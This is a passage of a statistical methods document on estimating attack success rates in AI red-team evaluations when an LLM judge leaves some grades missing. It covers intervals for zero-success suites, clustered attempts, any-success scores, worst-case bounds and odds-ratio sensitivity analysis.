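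None of these data sets had missing grades. When evaluators have to weight the grades, they can use the Wilson formula as an approximation by replacing n with an effective sample size, p̂(1 − p̂)/SE². For the weighted score of 18.0% in the 500-attempt example, the effective sample size is about 416, as before, and the interval is 14.6% to 22.0%. The approximation can't be used if there are no successes, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

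Small suites also make it hard to compare two models. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models answering the same questions, every non-Bayesian interval for the difference had poor coverage at small sizes. Pairing the answers normally helps because question difficulty affects both models alike, but a question can be paired only if both answers have grades. If each model lacks 12% of its grades and the gaps are unrelated, only 77% of the questions can be paired. For the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and isn't a simple average, the bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, while the Bayesian ones came close to their stated coverage.

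### Simulations with missing data

Wang and Chen show what happens to complete-case intervals as the sample grows. In their second simulation, they fitted a logistic regression in which one feature was sometimes missing, with a probability that depended on the outcome and the other features. The table gives the results for the coefficient of a feature that was always present.

| Method | Coverage, 150 cases | Width, 150 cases | Coverage, 250 cases | Width, 250 cases |
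|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | 79.6% | 2.51 | 66.5% | 1.79 |
| Weighting with a normal approximation | 83.4% | 1.81 | 78.2% | 1.30 |
| Imputation with empirical likelihood | 96.1% | 1.85 | 94.7% | 1.38 |
| Full data, nothing missing | 96.4% | 1.82 | 95.3% | 1.35 |

Adding 100 cases made complete-case coverage worse, as expected for a biased estimate. Imputation gave intervals of nearly the same width as the full data. This gain arose partly because the target was a regression coefficient, which depends on several features at once, so a case that lacks one feature still contributes the others. An attempt without a grade can contribute only its recorded features to an estimate of the attack success rate.

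Wang and colleagues tested EPI, their combination of empirical likelihood and prediction-powered inference, on data with labels missing completely at random. In a regression with 1,500 labelled cases, a test that should reject the true coefficients 10% of the time did so 9.3% to 10.0% of the time with polynomial features, and 7.9% to 10.7% of the time with features learned by a machine-learning model. The outcomes were continuous, so these results are weak evidence of how EPI handles rare successes in pass-or-fail grades.

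*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports the largest test on real model results. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, estimates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions by asking only some of them. It uses older models' results to predict which answers are most uncertain, gives those questions a higher chance of being asked, and corrects for the unequal chances by weighting each answer by the inverse of its question's chance. Wu and colleagues used public results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions. They treated the older half of the models as historical data and evaluated each newer model 100 times.

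With budgets of 2.5% to 25% of the questions, the 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. With a complete history, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. The coverage guarantee holds only for large samples. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple interval with guaranteed coverage at any sample size would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the score, even with 1,200 questions.

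They also deleted some of the older models' results from the history. The deletions were completely at random in the main tests, while some exploratory tests used structured gaps. The deletions affected which questions the method chose, and therefore its precision, but the new model's answers always had grades. The tests don't show how the intervals would perform if a judge refused to grade some of those answers.

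| Study | Intervals compared | Data | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Normal, bootstrap, Wilson, exact, Bayesian | Simulated pass-or-fail grades | Nothing |
| Wang and Chen | Empirical likelihood, weighted normal | Simulated measurements | One variable, under MCAR or MAR |
| Wang and colleagues | Empirical likelihood, several forms of PPI | Simulated continuous outcomes | Labels, under MCAR |
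| Wu and colleagues | Normal, with several ways of choosing questions | Real benchmark results | Questions not asked, by design |

None of these studies compares the normal approximation, empirical likelihood and resampling on real safety grades with known missingness. Guerdan and colleagues came closest when they removed human harm ratings from the DICES conversations, but they didn't test empirical likelihood or the bootstrap. Researchers could make a direct comparison fairly easily by taking a fully graded red-team log, hiding grades by a known rule, building each interval from the remaining grades and counting how often it contained the full-log score.

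### A suite with no successes

Suppose evaluators plan 200 attempts, the judge grades 180, and none of those succeed. The normal approximation, the bootstrap and empirical likelihood all give an interval from 0% to 0%. The normal approximation does so because its standard error is zero, the bootstrap because every resample contains only failures, and empirical likelihood because no reweighting of failures can produce a success.

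The exact method still works. If the true rate is p and the grades are missing completely at random, the chance of 180 failures is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) = 1.65%

The common shortcut 3/n gives an upper limit of 1.67%, and the one-sided Bayesian limit is 1.64%. The upper limits of two-sided intervals are slightly higher, at 2.03% for the exact method and 2.09% for Wilson.

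The collapse at zero also affects coverage when the true rate is low. If the true rate is 1%, a suite with 180 grades produces no successes 16.4% of the time, and every interval that collapses then misses the true rate. Binomial probabilities give the coverage of each method at this rate:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals (true rate 1%, 180 grades) |
|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 80.1% |
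| Percentile bootstrap | 82.6% |
| Normal approximation | 83.4% |
| Wilson | 96.4% |
| Bayesian | 96.4% |
| Exact | 99.0% |

The limit of 1.65% assumes MCAR. Suppose the suite had 100 standard and 100 severe attempts, with 98 and 82 grades, and grades were missing at random given severity. Any successes might all be among the severe attempts, which have fewer grades. With a success rate of 3.6% for severe attempts and 0% for standard ones, there would still be no successes among the graded attempts 5% of the time, so the upper limit on the overall rate is 1.79%.

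If the 20 missing grades might depend on the outputs, all 20 could be successes, and the rate among the 200 outputs could be as high as 10%. That is about six times the exact limit of 1.65%, even before allowing for sampling error. Grading those 20 by hand and finding only failures would lower the exact limit only to 1.49%, but it would rule out the 10% rate. For a claim about these 200 outputs alone, the 95% upper limit under MCAR is much lower, at one success in 200, or 0.5%, because two or more successes would all fall among the 20 missing grades less than 1% of the time.

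The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If the 180 grades came from 18 prompts with ten attempts each, and attempts at the same prompt always had the same result, evaluators would have only 18 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 15.3%. Evaluators can't use a clean log to estimate how strongly attempts at the same prompt are correlated, because all its grades are the same.

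Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two possible rates of harm, a higher one and a lower one, by dividing the probability of the result under the higher rate by its probability under the lower one. For n failures this likelihood ratio is

[ (1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate) ]ⁿ

If 180 attempts produce no successes, the likelihood ratio of a 1% success rate to a 0.5% rate is 0.40, so the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2.5. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.91, which is almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

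Kaur calculates that 299 clean attempts keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. It takes 458 clean attempts to raise the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate tenfold. For rarer harms, the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical. Even 100,000 clean attempts can't halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 relative to a rate half as high.

Seeing no successes can also be stronger evidence than seeing one. With 180 attempts, this happens when the higher rate is above about 0.39%. If the higher rate is 1%, evaluators should expect nearly two successes under it, so a single success is slight evidence for the lower rate.

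Kaur points out that the quality of the attacks matters more than their number. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do at a 0.1% harm rate. An attack that succeeds equally often on both models provides no evidence. These rates are illustrative, and evaluators rarely know how often an attack would succeed against an unsafe model.

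### Attempts that share a prompt or a judge

A clustered standard error allows for the correlation between attempts at the same prompt. It adds up the deviations within each prompt before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σₜ ( Σᵢ (yᵢₜ − ȳ) )² )

Here yᵢₜ is the grade of attempt i on prompt t, ȳ is the overall rate and n is the number of attempts. Suppose 100 prompts have five attempts each, and all five succeed on 18 prompts and fail on the other 82. The deviations from ȳ sum to 4.1 on each successful prompt and −0.9 on each of the others, so the standard error is √(18 × 16.81 + 82 × 0.81)/500, or 3.84 percentage points. Treating the 500 attempts as independent would give 1.72 percentage points. If some grades are missing, evaluators can replace yᵢₜ with each attempt's term in the weighted or doubly robust estimate, and ȳ with the estimate itself.

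The formula needs a reasonable number of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped by task and found that clustered standard errors still gave poor coverage on small suites. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task had the right coverage at every suite size. They also used that model to generate the data, so the test shows how well it performs under ideal conditions.

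With more inputs, the choice of method matters little. In Indeed's simulation of 200 inputs with five runs each, a normal interval based on each input's average had 94.7% coverage, compared with 95.2% for a bootstrap that resampled whole inputs, and the two intervals were almost equally wide.

For a claim about new prompts, evaluators usually gain more precision from adding prompts than from repeating them. With a success rate of 18% and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same prompt, trying 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.2 points, while making five attempts at each of 200 prompts gives 2.1 points. At this correlation, repeating a fixed set of prompts cannot reduce the standard error below √0.5, or 71%, of its single-attempt value.

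A claim about a fixed set of prompts needs a different interval. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a study of repeated coding tests in which the ordinary binomial interval was about twice as wide as needed for the existing problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones.

Several grades can also come from the same judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models classify 141 model responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperature settings and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and wording for about 4%. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value 80% of the time, compared with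 93% for intervals that included the other sources of variation.

Adding prompts doesn't remove uncertainty about the choice of judge, so coverage can get worse as the suite grows. Messing estimates that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the score. The 44% figure depends on the statistical model (a logistic model gives 87%) and comes from data in which 94% of classifications were "safe". Messing also dropped three responses because the tested model had refused, although most safety scores would count a refusal as safe.

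### Scores that count any success

Some red-team evaluations count a prompt as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing such a score with a single-attempt rate, because the two measure different things. When they raised the model's temperature in tests on 100 harmful prompts, the average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts varied much more widely. A score that counts any success can therefore change even when the average single-attempt rate stays the same.

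Missing grades bias these scores even when the grades are missing completely at random. Suppose evaluators make ten attempts at each prompt, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 10% of the grades are missing at random. The true share of broken prompts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

One graded success is enough to show that a prompt is broken, but evaluators need all ten grades to show that it isn't. The log will therefore contain

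- at least one graded success for 36.9% of prompts (1 − 0.955¹⁰)
- ten graded failures for 20.9% (0.855¹⁰)
- no graded success and at least one missing grade for the other 42.2%

Dropping the unresolved prompts gives 36.9/(36.9 + 20.9), or 63.9%, while counting them as unbroken gives 36.9%. Dropping them is much worse, because evaluators saw only failures on nearly all of them.

Keeping only the prompts with all ten grades would be unbiased, but just 35% of prompts have them. A better estimator applies inverse-probability weighting to each attempt before combining them. Whether a prompt is broken can be written as

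1 − (1 − Y₁)(1 − Y₂)…(1 − Y₁₀)

where each Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let π be the chance that a grade is available, here 0.9. Replace each Y with Y/π if the grade is available and with 0 if it is missing. On average this equals Y, and because the grades go missing independently, the average of the whole product is also correct. Each graded success contributes a factor of 1 − 1/π, and every other attempt contributes 1. A prompt with c graded successes therefore counts as

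1 − (1 − 1/π)ᶜ

The table shows the expected results for 1,000 prompts.

| Graded successes | Prompts | Each counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 631 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 297 | 1.111 | 330 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.988 | 62 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.001 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | | 401 |

The estimate is 40.1%, as it should be. With 100 prompts, its standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 4.9 if no grades were missing and 8.3 if evaluators kept only the prompts with all ten grades. Evaluators can get an interval by resampling whole prompts and re-estimating π each time.

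This estimator works even if some prompts are easier to break than others. It needs the number of graded successes, so evaluators can't stop at the first one. It also requires grades to go missing independently. If a judge refuses a whole topic, all ten grades for a prompt may be missing together, and evaluators should treat the prompt as missing. The estimator becomes unstable as more grades go missing. For example, when half are missing, a prompt counts as 2 if it has an odd number of graded successes and 0 if it has an even number.

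Evaluators who are missing many grades can report the chance of a success in fewer attempts. For a prompt with m grades and c successes, the chance that k of those grades, chosen at random, include a success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Ye traces this unbiased estimator to a 2021 paper. With k = 5, almost every prompt in the example has enough grades, and a prompt with one success in nine grades counts as 0.56. The score then answers a different question, since the true rate for five attempts is 22.6%.

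Simpler shortcuts can be badly biased. Putting each prompt's own success rate into 1 − (1 − rate)¹⁰ would give 28.3% on average, even with no grades missing, because every prompt with ten failures counts as unbreakable. Using the overall rate of 5% gives the right answer only if all prompts are equally easy to break. If half the prompts were unbreakable and the other half had a 10% chance per attempt, the true share of broken prompts would be 32.6%, but this shortcut would give 40.1%.

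Ye tested a bootstrap built on the first of these shortcuts for several targets that depend on each problem's success rate. Its coverage was too low in 41 of 135 simulated settings. Ye's alternative considers every possible distribution of success rates across the problems and keeps those that fit the observed counts. Its coverage is at least as high as stated for any number of problems and runs, but its intervals are often wider. With 32 runs per problem, they were typically 1.3 times as wide as those from an existing method that is valid only in large samples. With 128 runs, the widths were about equal. On real data, Ye's intervals were wider with both 32 and 128 runs. Ye's method also assumes the same number of runs for every problem, so evaluators with missing grades would first have to randomly choose an equal number of grades from each problem.

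No method can reliably predict success over many more attempts than the evaluators made. If a prompt fails ten times, its success rate per attempt could still be anywhere from zero to 25.9%, the exact one-sided upper limit. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. Ye recommends reporting only a lower limit for predictions that extend so far beyond the attempts made.

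### Choosing an interval

Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer one method, because every interval takes almost no time to compute compared with running the evaluation. The methods differ more in how hard they are to implement. Standard software gives Wilson and exact intervals in a line of code, but only for simple pass-or-fail counts. The bootstrap handles almost any score, as long as evaluators repeat every weighting and imputation step in each resample. Empirical likelihood needs a solver and sometimes a corrected cutoff, so it is worth using mainly for skewed numerical scores or several metrics at once.

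Evaluators should also compare the share of missing grades with the width of the interval. If 1% of grades are missing and the interval is 7 points wide, assumptions about the missing grades can change the score by at most about 1 point. In the 500-attempt example, 12% of grades are missing, so these assumptions could matter more than the choice of interval.

The cutoffs in this table are rough judgements, not results from a simulation.

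| Sample size | Success rate | Grade type | Missing grades | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 grades | At least one success | Pass or fail | None, or MCAR | Wilson or Bayesian |
| Under 300 grades | At least one success | Pass or fail | MAR given a few groups | Weighted score with a Wilson interval, using the effective sample size |
| 300 grades or more | At least 20 successes and 20 failures | Pass or fail | MAR, with no group almost entirely ungraded | Weighted or doubly robust score with a normal, bootstrap or empirical-likelihood interval |
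| 300 grades or more | Fewer than 20 successes, but not zero | Pass or fail | MCAR, or MAR given a few groups | Wilson, with the effective sample size if weighted |
| Any | No successes | Pass or fail | MCAR, or MAR given a few groups | Exact one-sided limit, allowing for successes in the least-graded group |
| 100 grades or more | Mostly zeros, a few high scores | Numerical | MAR | Empirical likelihood with balance equations, or BCa bootstrap |
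| 50 prompts or more | Any except zero | Average of repeated attempts | MAR | Clustered standard error, or bootstrap of whole prompts |
| Under 50 prompts | Any | Average of repeated attempts | None, or MCAR | Bayesian model with a separate rate for each prompt |
| 50 prompts or more | Any except zero | Any success in k attempts | Under 20%, independent between attempts | Weighted count 1 − (1 − 1/π)ᶜ, with a bootstrap of whole prompts |
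| 50 prompts or more | Any except zero | Any success in k attempts | 20% or more, independent between attempts | Unbiased estimate for fewer attempts, with a bootstrap of whole prompts |
| Any | Any | Any | Possibly MNAR, and a larger share than the interval's width | Re-grading audit first, with worst-case bounds until it is complete |

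## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when missingness may depend on the grade

A re-grading audit takes time, and sometimes the outputs no longer exist. Without an audit, evaluators who suspect that a judge skips successes more often than failures can report the full range of scores compatible with the log, or show how the score changes as their assumption about the missing grades moves away from MAR.

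### Worst-case bounds

The true success rate in the 500-attempt example is a weighted average of two rates:

true rate = 0.88 × rate among graded attempts + 0.12 × rate among ungraded attempts

The rate among graded attempts is 16.8%, and 12% of attempts are ungraded. The rate among the ungraded attempts could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 14.8% and 26.8%. For a pass-or-fail score, the width of these worst-case bounds always equals the share of missing grades, here 12 points. Running ten times as many attempts wouldn't narrow the bounds if the judge still left 12% ungraded. For a harm score from 0 to 10 with the same share missing, the bounds would be 1.2 points apart.

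*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician William Cochran, who tried it on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski revived it in 1990 and applied it widely. Economists call a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value, however large the sample.

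### Adding sampling error to the bounds

The bounds of 14.8% and 26.8% are exact for the model's 500 outputs. For the wider population of attempts, each bound is an estimate with its own standard error. The lower bound is an average in which every missing grade counts as 0, so its standard error is √(0.148 × 0.852 / 500), or 1.59 percentage points. The upper bound, in which every missing grade counts as 1, has a standard error of 1.98 percentage points.

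Horowitz and Manski proposed intervals in 2000 that cover the whole range between the true limits with a stated probability. In the example, extending each estimated limit outwards by 1.96 standard errors gives 11.7% to 30.7%. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that researchers may only want to cover the true value, which is a single point somewhere in the range. A narrower interval is enough for that:

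14.8% − 1.645 × 1.59 = 12.2%

26.8% + 1.645 × 1.98 = 30.1%

The multiplier is smaller because the true rate can be close to only one of the limits. Suppose the true rate is 26.8%. The interval could end too low to include it, but would start too high only if the estimated lower limit were more than nine standard errors above its true value. The evaluator can therefore allow the entire 5% chance of error on one side, and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. If the true rate is well inside the range, the interval almost never misses it.

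This reasoning fails when very few grades are missing, because the true rate is then close to both limits. Using 1.645 regardless would produce an absurd result. At a success rate of about 17%, an ordinary interval from 500 grades is 6.6 points wide. If one grade went missing and the evaluator switched to 1.645, the interval would shrink to 5.7 points, and its coverage would be not much above 90%. Imbens and Manski avoid this by choosing the multiplier C that solves

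Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where w is the estimated distance between the limits, s is the larger of their standard errors and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Missing grades out of 500 | w/s | Multiplier C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 1.645 |

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the original proof relied on a hidden condition, that the estimate of w must become extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. Missing grades satisfy this condition because an evaluator with no missing grades knows that the width is exactly zero. The condition can fail when the two limits are calculated separately, and Stoye provides a different interval for those cases. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how conferences match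 reviewers to papers, intervals that treated the missing share as known were nearly identical to intervals that didn't.

Imbens and Manski say the choice between the two kinds of interval depends on the application. For a single claim about the model's true success rate, the interval from 12.2% to 30.1% is enough. An evaluator might prefer the wider interval, from 11.7% to 30.7%, if readers will make their own assumptions about the missing grades, because it is designed to cover the success rates implied by all of those assumptions at once.

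Some readers want a single margin of error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose one for election polls, where most people don't respond. Their total margin of error is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias). At the observed rates, the complete-case estimate of 16.8% could be too low by 10.0 points, and its standard error is 1.8 points, so the total margin is √(10.0² + 1.8²), or about 10.1 points. Reporting the midpoint of the bounds, 20.8%, would reduce the largest possible bias to 6 points and the total margin to 6.2.

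### Restrictions that narrow the bounds

Evaluators often know something about the missing grades without knowing enough to assume MAR. In economics, *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) studies assumptions that replace an equality with a weak inequality. The same can be done with MAR, which requires that ungraded attempts succeed exactly as often as graded ones of the same severity. The monotone assumption that they succeed at least as often raises the lower limit from 14.8% to the MAR estimate of 18.0% and leaves the upper limit at 26.8%. With sampling error included, the interval runs from 14.9% to 30.1%.

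A higher success rate among grades recovered by retrying would support this restriction. The restriction would be wrong if many of the missing grades came from agents that ran out of time on hopeless attacks.

The causes in the log can lower the upper limit. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, recommend a separate assumption for each reason that a patient's result is missing. A patient who left a trial because of deteriorating health counts as a treatment failure, for example, while one who moved away gets the same risk as the patients who stayed. Suppose the 60 missing grades have three causes:

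| Cause | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge refused | 2 | 30 |
| Malformed judge output | 6 | 10 |
| Server outage before the attempt ran | 2 | 10 |

The evaluator might allow refusals to depend on the grade but assume that the other two causes of missing grades don't. Attempts with malformed judge output then succeed as often as graded ones. The attempts lost to the outage never reached the judge, so they should resemble all the attempts that did, including those the judge refused to grade. If none of the 32 refused attempts succeeded, the overall success rate is 16.1%, and if all of them did, it is 22.8%. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) takes a similar approach to estimating how common HIV is in Malawi.

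A second judge's verdicts can narrow the range much further. In the earlier example, the second judge flagged 28 of the 50 ungraded severe outputs. Assuming it was as accurate on these as on graded outputs gave an estimate of 21.0%. An evaluator who doubts that assumption could assume instead that the judge still catches 80% of successes but wrongly flags anywhere from 20% to 40% of the ungraded failures. At 40%, the estimated number of successes among the 50 falls from 30 to 20, and the overall rate falls to 19.0%.

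Chen and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the second judge's verdicts may contain too little detail to determine the score, even if its accuracy is the same on graded and ungraded outputs. For instance, yes-or-no verdicts can't determine the average of a harm score from 0 to 10, because many distributions of harm scores would produce the same share of yes verdicts. Their method uses two linear programs to find the lowest and highest averages that fit the data. In their test on customer-service conversations, adding simple language-model measurements narrowed this range by about 89% on average.

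| Restriction on the missing grades | Range | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% to 26.8% | None needed |
| Success at least as common as among graded attempts of the same severity | 18.0% to 26.8% | Higher success rates among grades recovered by retrying |
| Only refusals depend on the grade | 16.1% to 22.8% | Verdicts recovered from malformed text match similar first-pass grades, and the outage hit attempts at random |
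| Both of the above | 18.0% to 22.8% | Both of the above |
| Success rate within 20 points of the graded rate for the same severity | 15.8% to 20.4% | Audits of the same judge on earlier, similar evaluations |
| Second judge wrongly flags 20% to 40% of ungraded severe failures | 19.0% to 21.0% | Blind human grades for outputs close to the ones the judge refuses |

The last range also assumes that the standard attempts are missing at random and that the second judge catches 80% of successes. None of the ranges includes sampling error. Some restrictions define a limit as the largest or smallest of several estimates. Such a limit isn't normally distributed even in large samples, so the Imbens and Manski interval needs a modification. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* gives one for such limits.

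An audit can also leave some grades missing. Coppock, Gerber, Green and Kern (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, combine a follow-up sample with worst-case bounds, so the bounds have to cover only the cases that the follow-up also fails to resolve.

### The odds-ratio tilt

Bounds give the extremes but not the scores in between. To see those, evaluators can let a single number, d, measure the departure from MAR. Within each severity level, the odds of success among ungraded attempts are d times the odds among graded ones. If g is the success rate among graded attempts, the rate among ungraded ones is

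m = d × g / (1 − g + d × g)

Higgins and colleagues call d the informative missingness odds ratio. Setting d to 0 counts every missing grade as a failure, setting it to 1 assumes grades are missing at random (MAR), and making it infinite counts every missing grade as a success. They note that smoking studies commonly assume that everyone who drops out is still smoking. This implies that everyone who quits stays in contact with the study, which they say researchers would rarely believe.

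For severe attempts, g is 30%, so the odds of success are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by d = 3 gives odds of 9 to 7, or a 56.3% success rate, which means about 28 successes among the 50 ungraded severe attempts. The same calculation gives an estimated 2.5 successes among the 10 ungraded standard attempts. Adding both estimates to the graded successes gives an overall rate of 104.6 out of 500, or 20.9%.

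| d | Ungraded standard attempts that succeed | Ungraded severe attempts that succeed | Overall rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 14.8% | 11.7% to 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 16.7% | 13.2% to 20.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 18.0% | 14.3% to 21.7% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 46.2% | 19.8% | 15.9% to 23.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 56.3% | 20.9% | 17.0% to 24.9% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 68.2% | 22.3% | 18.3% to 26.3% |
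| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 26.8% | 22.9% to 30.7% |

Each interval is calculated as if its value of d were known. The simplest method is to bootstrap the log and fill in each resample's missing grades at rates based on that resample's g and the chosen d.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its attack success rate is below 20%. The estimate reaches 20% when d is about 2.2, which is called the tipping point. At that value, about 24 of the 50 ungraded severe attempts would have succeeded, compared with 15 under MAR. The evaluators then have to decide whether 24 is plausible, which is easier than judging an odds ratio.

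The intervals also have tipping points, lying entirely below 20% only if d is less than about 0.5 and entirely above it only if d is more than about 10. Between those values, the evaluation can't establish which side of the threshold the model is on, even if the correct d is known. A developer who wanted a clear answer would need more attempts as well as better information about the missing grades.

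*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) treats missing data as a mixture of two kinds, which suggests another scale. Suppose that at each severity level, a share f of the missing grades are missing because the attack succeeded, and the rest are missing at random given severity. The number of successes among the 60 ungraded attempts is then 60f + 16(1 − f). The overall rate reaches 20% when f is 23%, or about 14 of the 60 attempts.

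### Choosing a range for d

The graded attempts can't show which value of d is right. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* recommends asking experts for likely values. But in lecture slides, Robins (2015) calls a similar quantity a "lousy sensitivity parameter" because subject-matter experts struggle to give a range for an odds ratio. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* prefers the ratio of the two success rates, which is easier to understand. However, some ratios give impossible rates, such as 120% when a 30% success rate is multiplied by 4.

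Evaluators can avoid both difficulties by asking for a count and converting it to d. An expert who has read some refused outputs from earlier evaluations might say that between 15 and 35 of the 50 ungraded severe attempts probably succeeded. Those counts correspond to d = 1 and d = 5.4.

*Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) suggests judging a tilt against the estimated effects of observed variables. In the example, the odds of a missing grade are 50 to 150 for severe attempts and 10 to 290 for standard ones, so severity multiplies the odds by 9.7. This figure is comparable to d, because d can also be interpreted as the effect of success on the odds of a missing grade. *Participants' outcomes gone missing within a network of interventions* describes this version as the odds of a missing result among people who had the event, divided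 by the odds among people who didn't. Within one severity level, both interpretations give the same number. With d = 3, the judge skips 38% of severe successes and 17% of severe failures.

If success affected missingness as strongly as severity does, d would be 9.7. If its effect were half as strong on the logarithmic scale, d would be √9.7, or about 3.1. This comparison is only a guide, because the unseen grade could affect missingness more than severity does. For example, d could be much larger if the judge refuses to grade an output specifically because it is harmful.

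Evidence from retries, a second judge or a re-grading audit is more persuasive, and the audit can replace an assumed tilt with an estimate. In the earlier example, half of the audited attempts succeeded, which corresponds to a d of about 2.9. Evaluators can also use different values of d for different causes of missing grades, such as 1 for malformed output and 1 to 5 for refusals.

Once evaluators have a range for d, they can treat the scores at its two ends as bounds. For d between 1 and 3, the score runs from 18.0% to 20.9%, and the Imbens and Manski interval runs from 14.9% to 24.3%. The interval's multiplier is 1.65 because the bounds, though fairly close, are 1.4 standard errors apart.

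Higgins and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, which gives d a probability distribution instead of a range. Suppose the evaluator's best guess is 2, with a 95% chance that d is between 0.75 and 5.3. Uncertainty about d then contributes about 1.4 points, which combines with a standard error of 2.0 to give a total of 2.4 and an interval of roughly 15.0% to 24.5%. This method gives a single interval, but it depends on a guess that the evaluator can't correct from the log. Running more attempts would shrink the 2.0 and leave the 1.4 almost unchanged.

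### Comparing two models

Evaluators might hope that problems with a judge cancel out when they use it to compare two models. This works only if the missing grades affect both scores equally. Call the model in the 500-attempt example Model 1, and suppose Model 2 faces the same attempts with the same judge:

| Model | Standard successes | Severe successes | Missing grades | Rate under MAR | Worst-case bounds |
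|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 29 of 290 graded | 45 of 150 graded | 60 | 18.0% | 14.8% to 26.8% |
| Model 2 | 39 of 300 graded | 76 of 190 graded | 10 | 23.8% | 23.0% to 25.0% |

Under MAR, Model 1 looks safer by 5.8 points. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 11.1 points, which just excludes zero. (Results on the same attempts usually move together, which would make the interval somewhat narrower.)

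The worst-case bounds for the difference combine the best case for one model with the worst case for the other. Model 2's rate minus Model 1's could be as low as 23.0 − 26.8 = −3.8 points or as high as 25.0 − 14.8 = 10.2 points, so the ranking can reverse. This range is 14 points wide, the sum of the two models' missing shares. With sampling error, the interval runs from −8.3 to 14.3 points.

| d for Model 1 | d for Model 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
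|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.0% | 23.8% | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 3 | 20.9% | 24.3% | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 1/3 | 20.9% | 23.4% | 2.4 points |
| 1/3 | 3 | 16.1% | 24.3% | 8.2 points |
| Infinite | Infinite | 26.8% | 25.0% | −1.8 points |
| Infinite | 0 | 26.8% | 23.0% | −3.8 points |

Applying the same tilt d to both models still shifts the estimated difference between them, because Model 1 has six times as many missing grades. The interval for the difference includes zero once the common d reaches about 1.3, but the ranking changes only when it exceeds about 16. The best guess that Model 1 is ahead is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that its advantage is statistically significant is fragile.

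When two groups have similar shares missing, the comparison depends mostly on whether their tilts differ. *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, a meta-analysis of fertility trials, tested tilts of 2 and 0.5 for the treated and untreated groups. The pooled odds ratio for clinical pregnancy was 1.23 in the main analysis, 1.22 or 1.26 when both groups had the same tilt, and 1.04 or 1.47 when one group had a tilt of 2 and the other 0.5. The 95% interval excluded 1 (no effect) when missing treated patients were assumed to have done better than observed ones and missing untreated patients were assumed to have done worse.

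Using the same judge and instructions is only a weak reason to expect similar tilts, because one model may write more explicitly than the other when an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if each is a valid measurement of a quantity worth comparing. A judge that skips more of one model's successes breaks this condition. Auditing a few missing grades from each model would reveal the problem, which a confidence interval for sampling error won't show.

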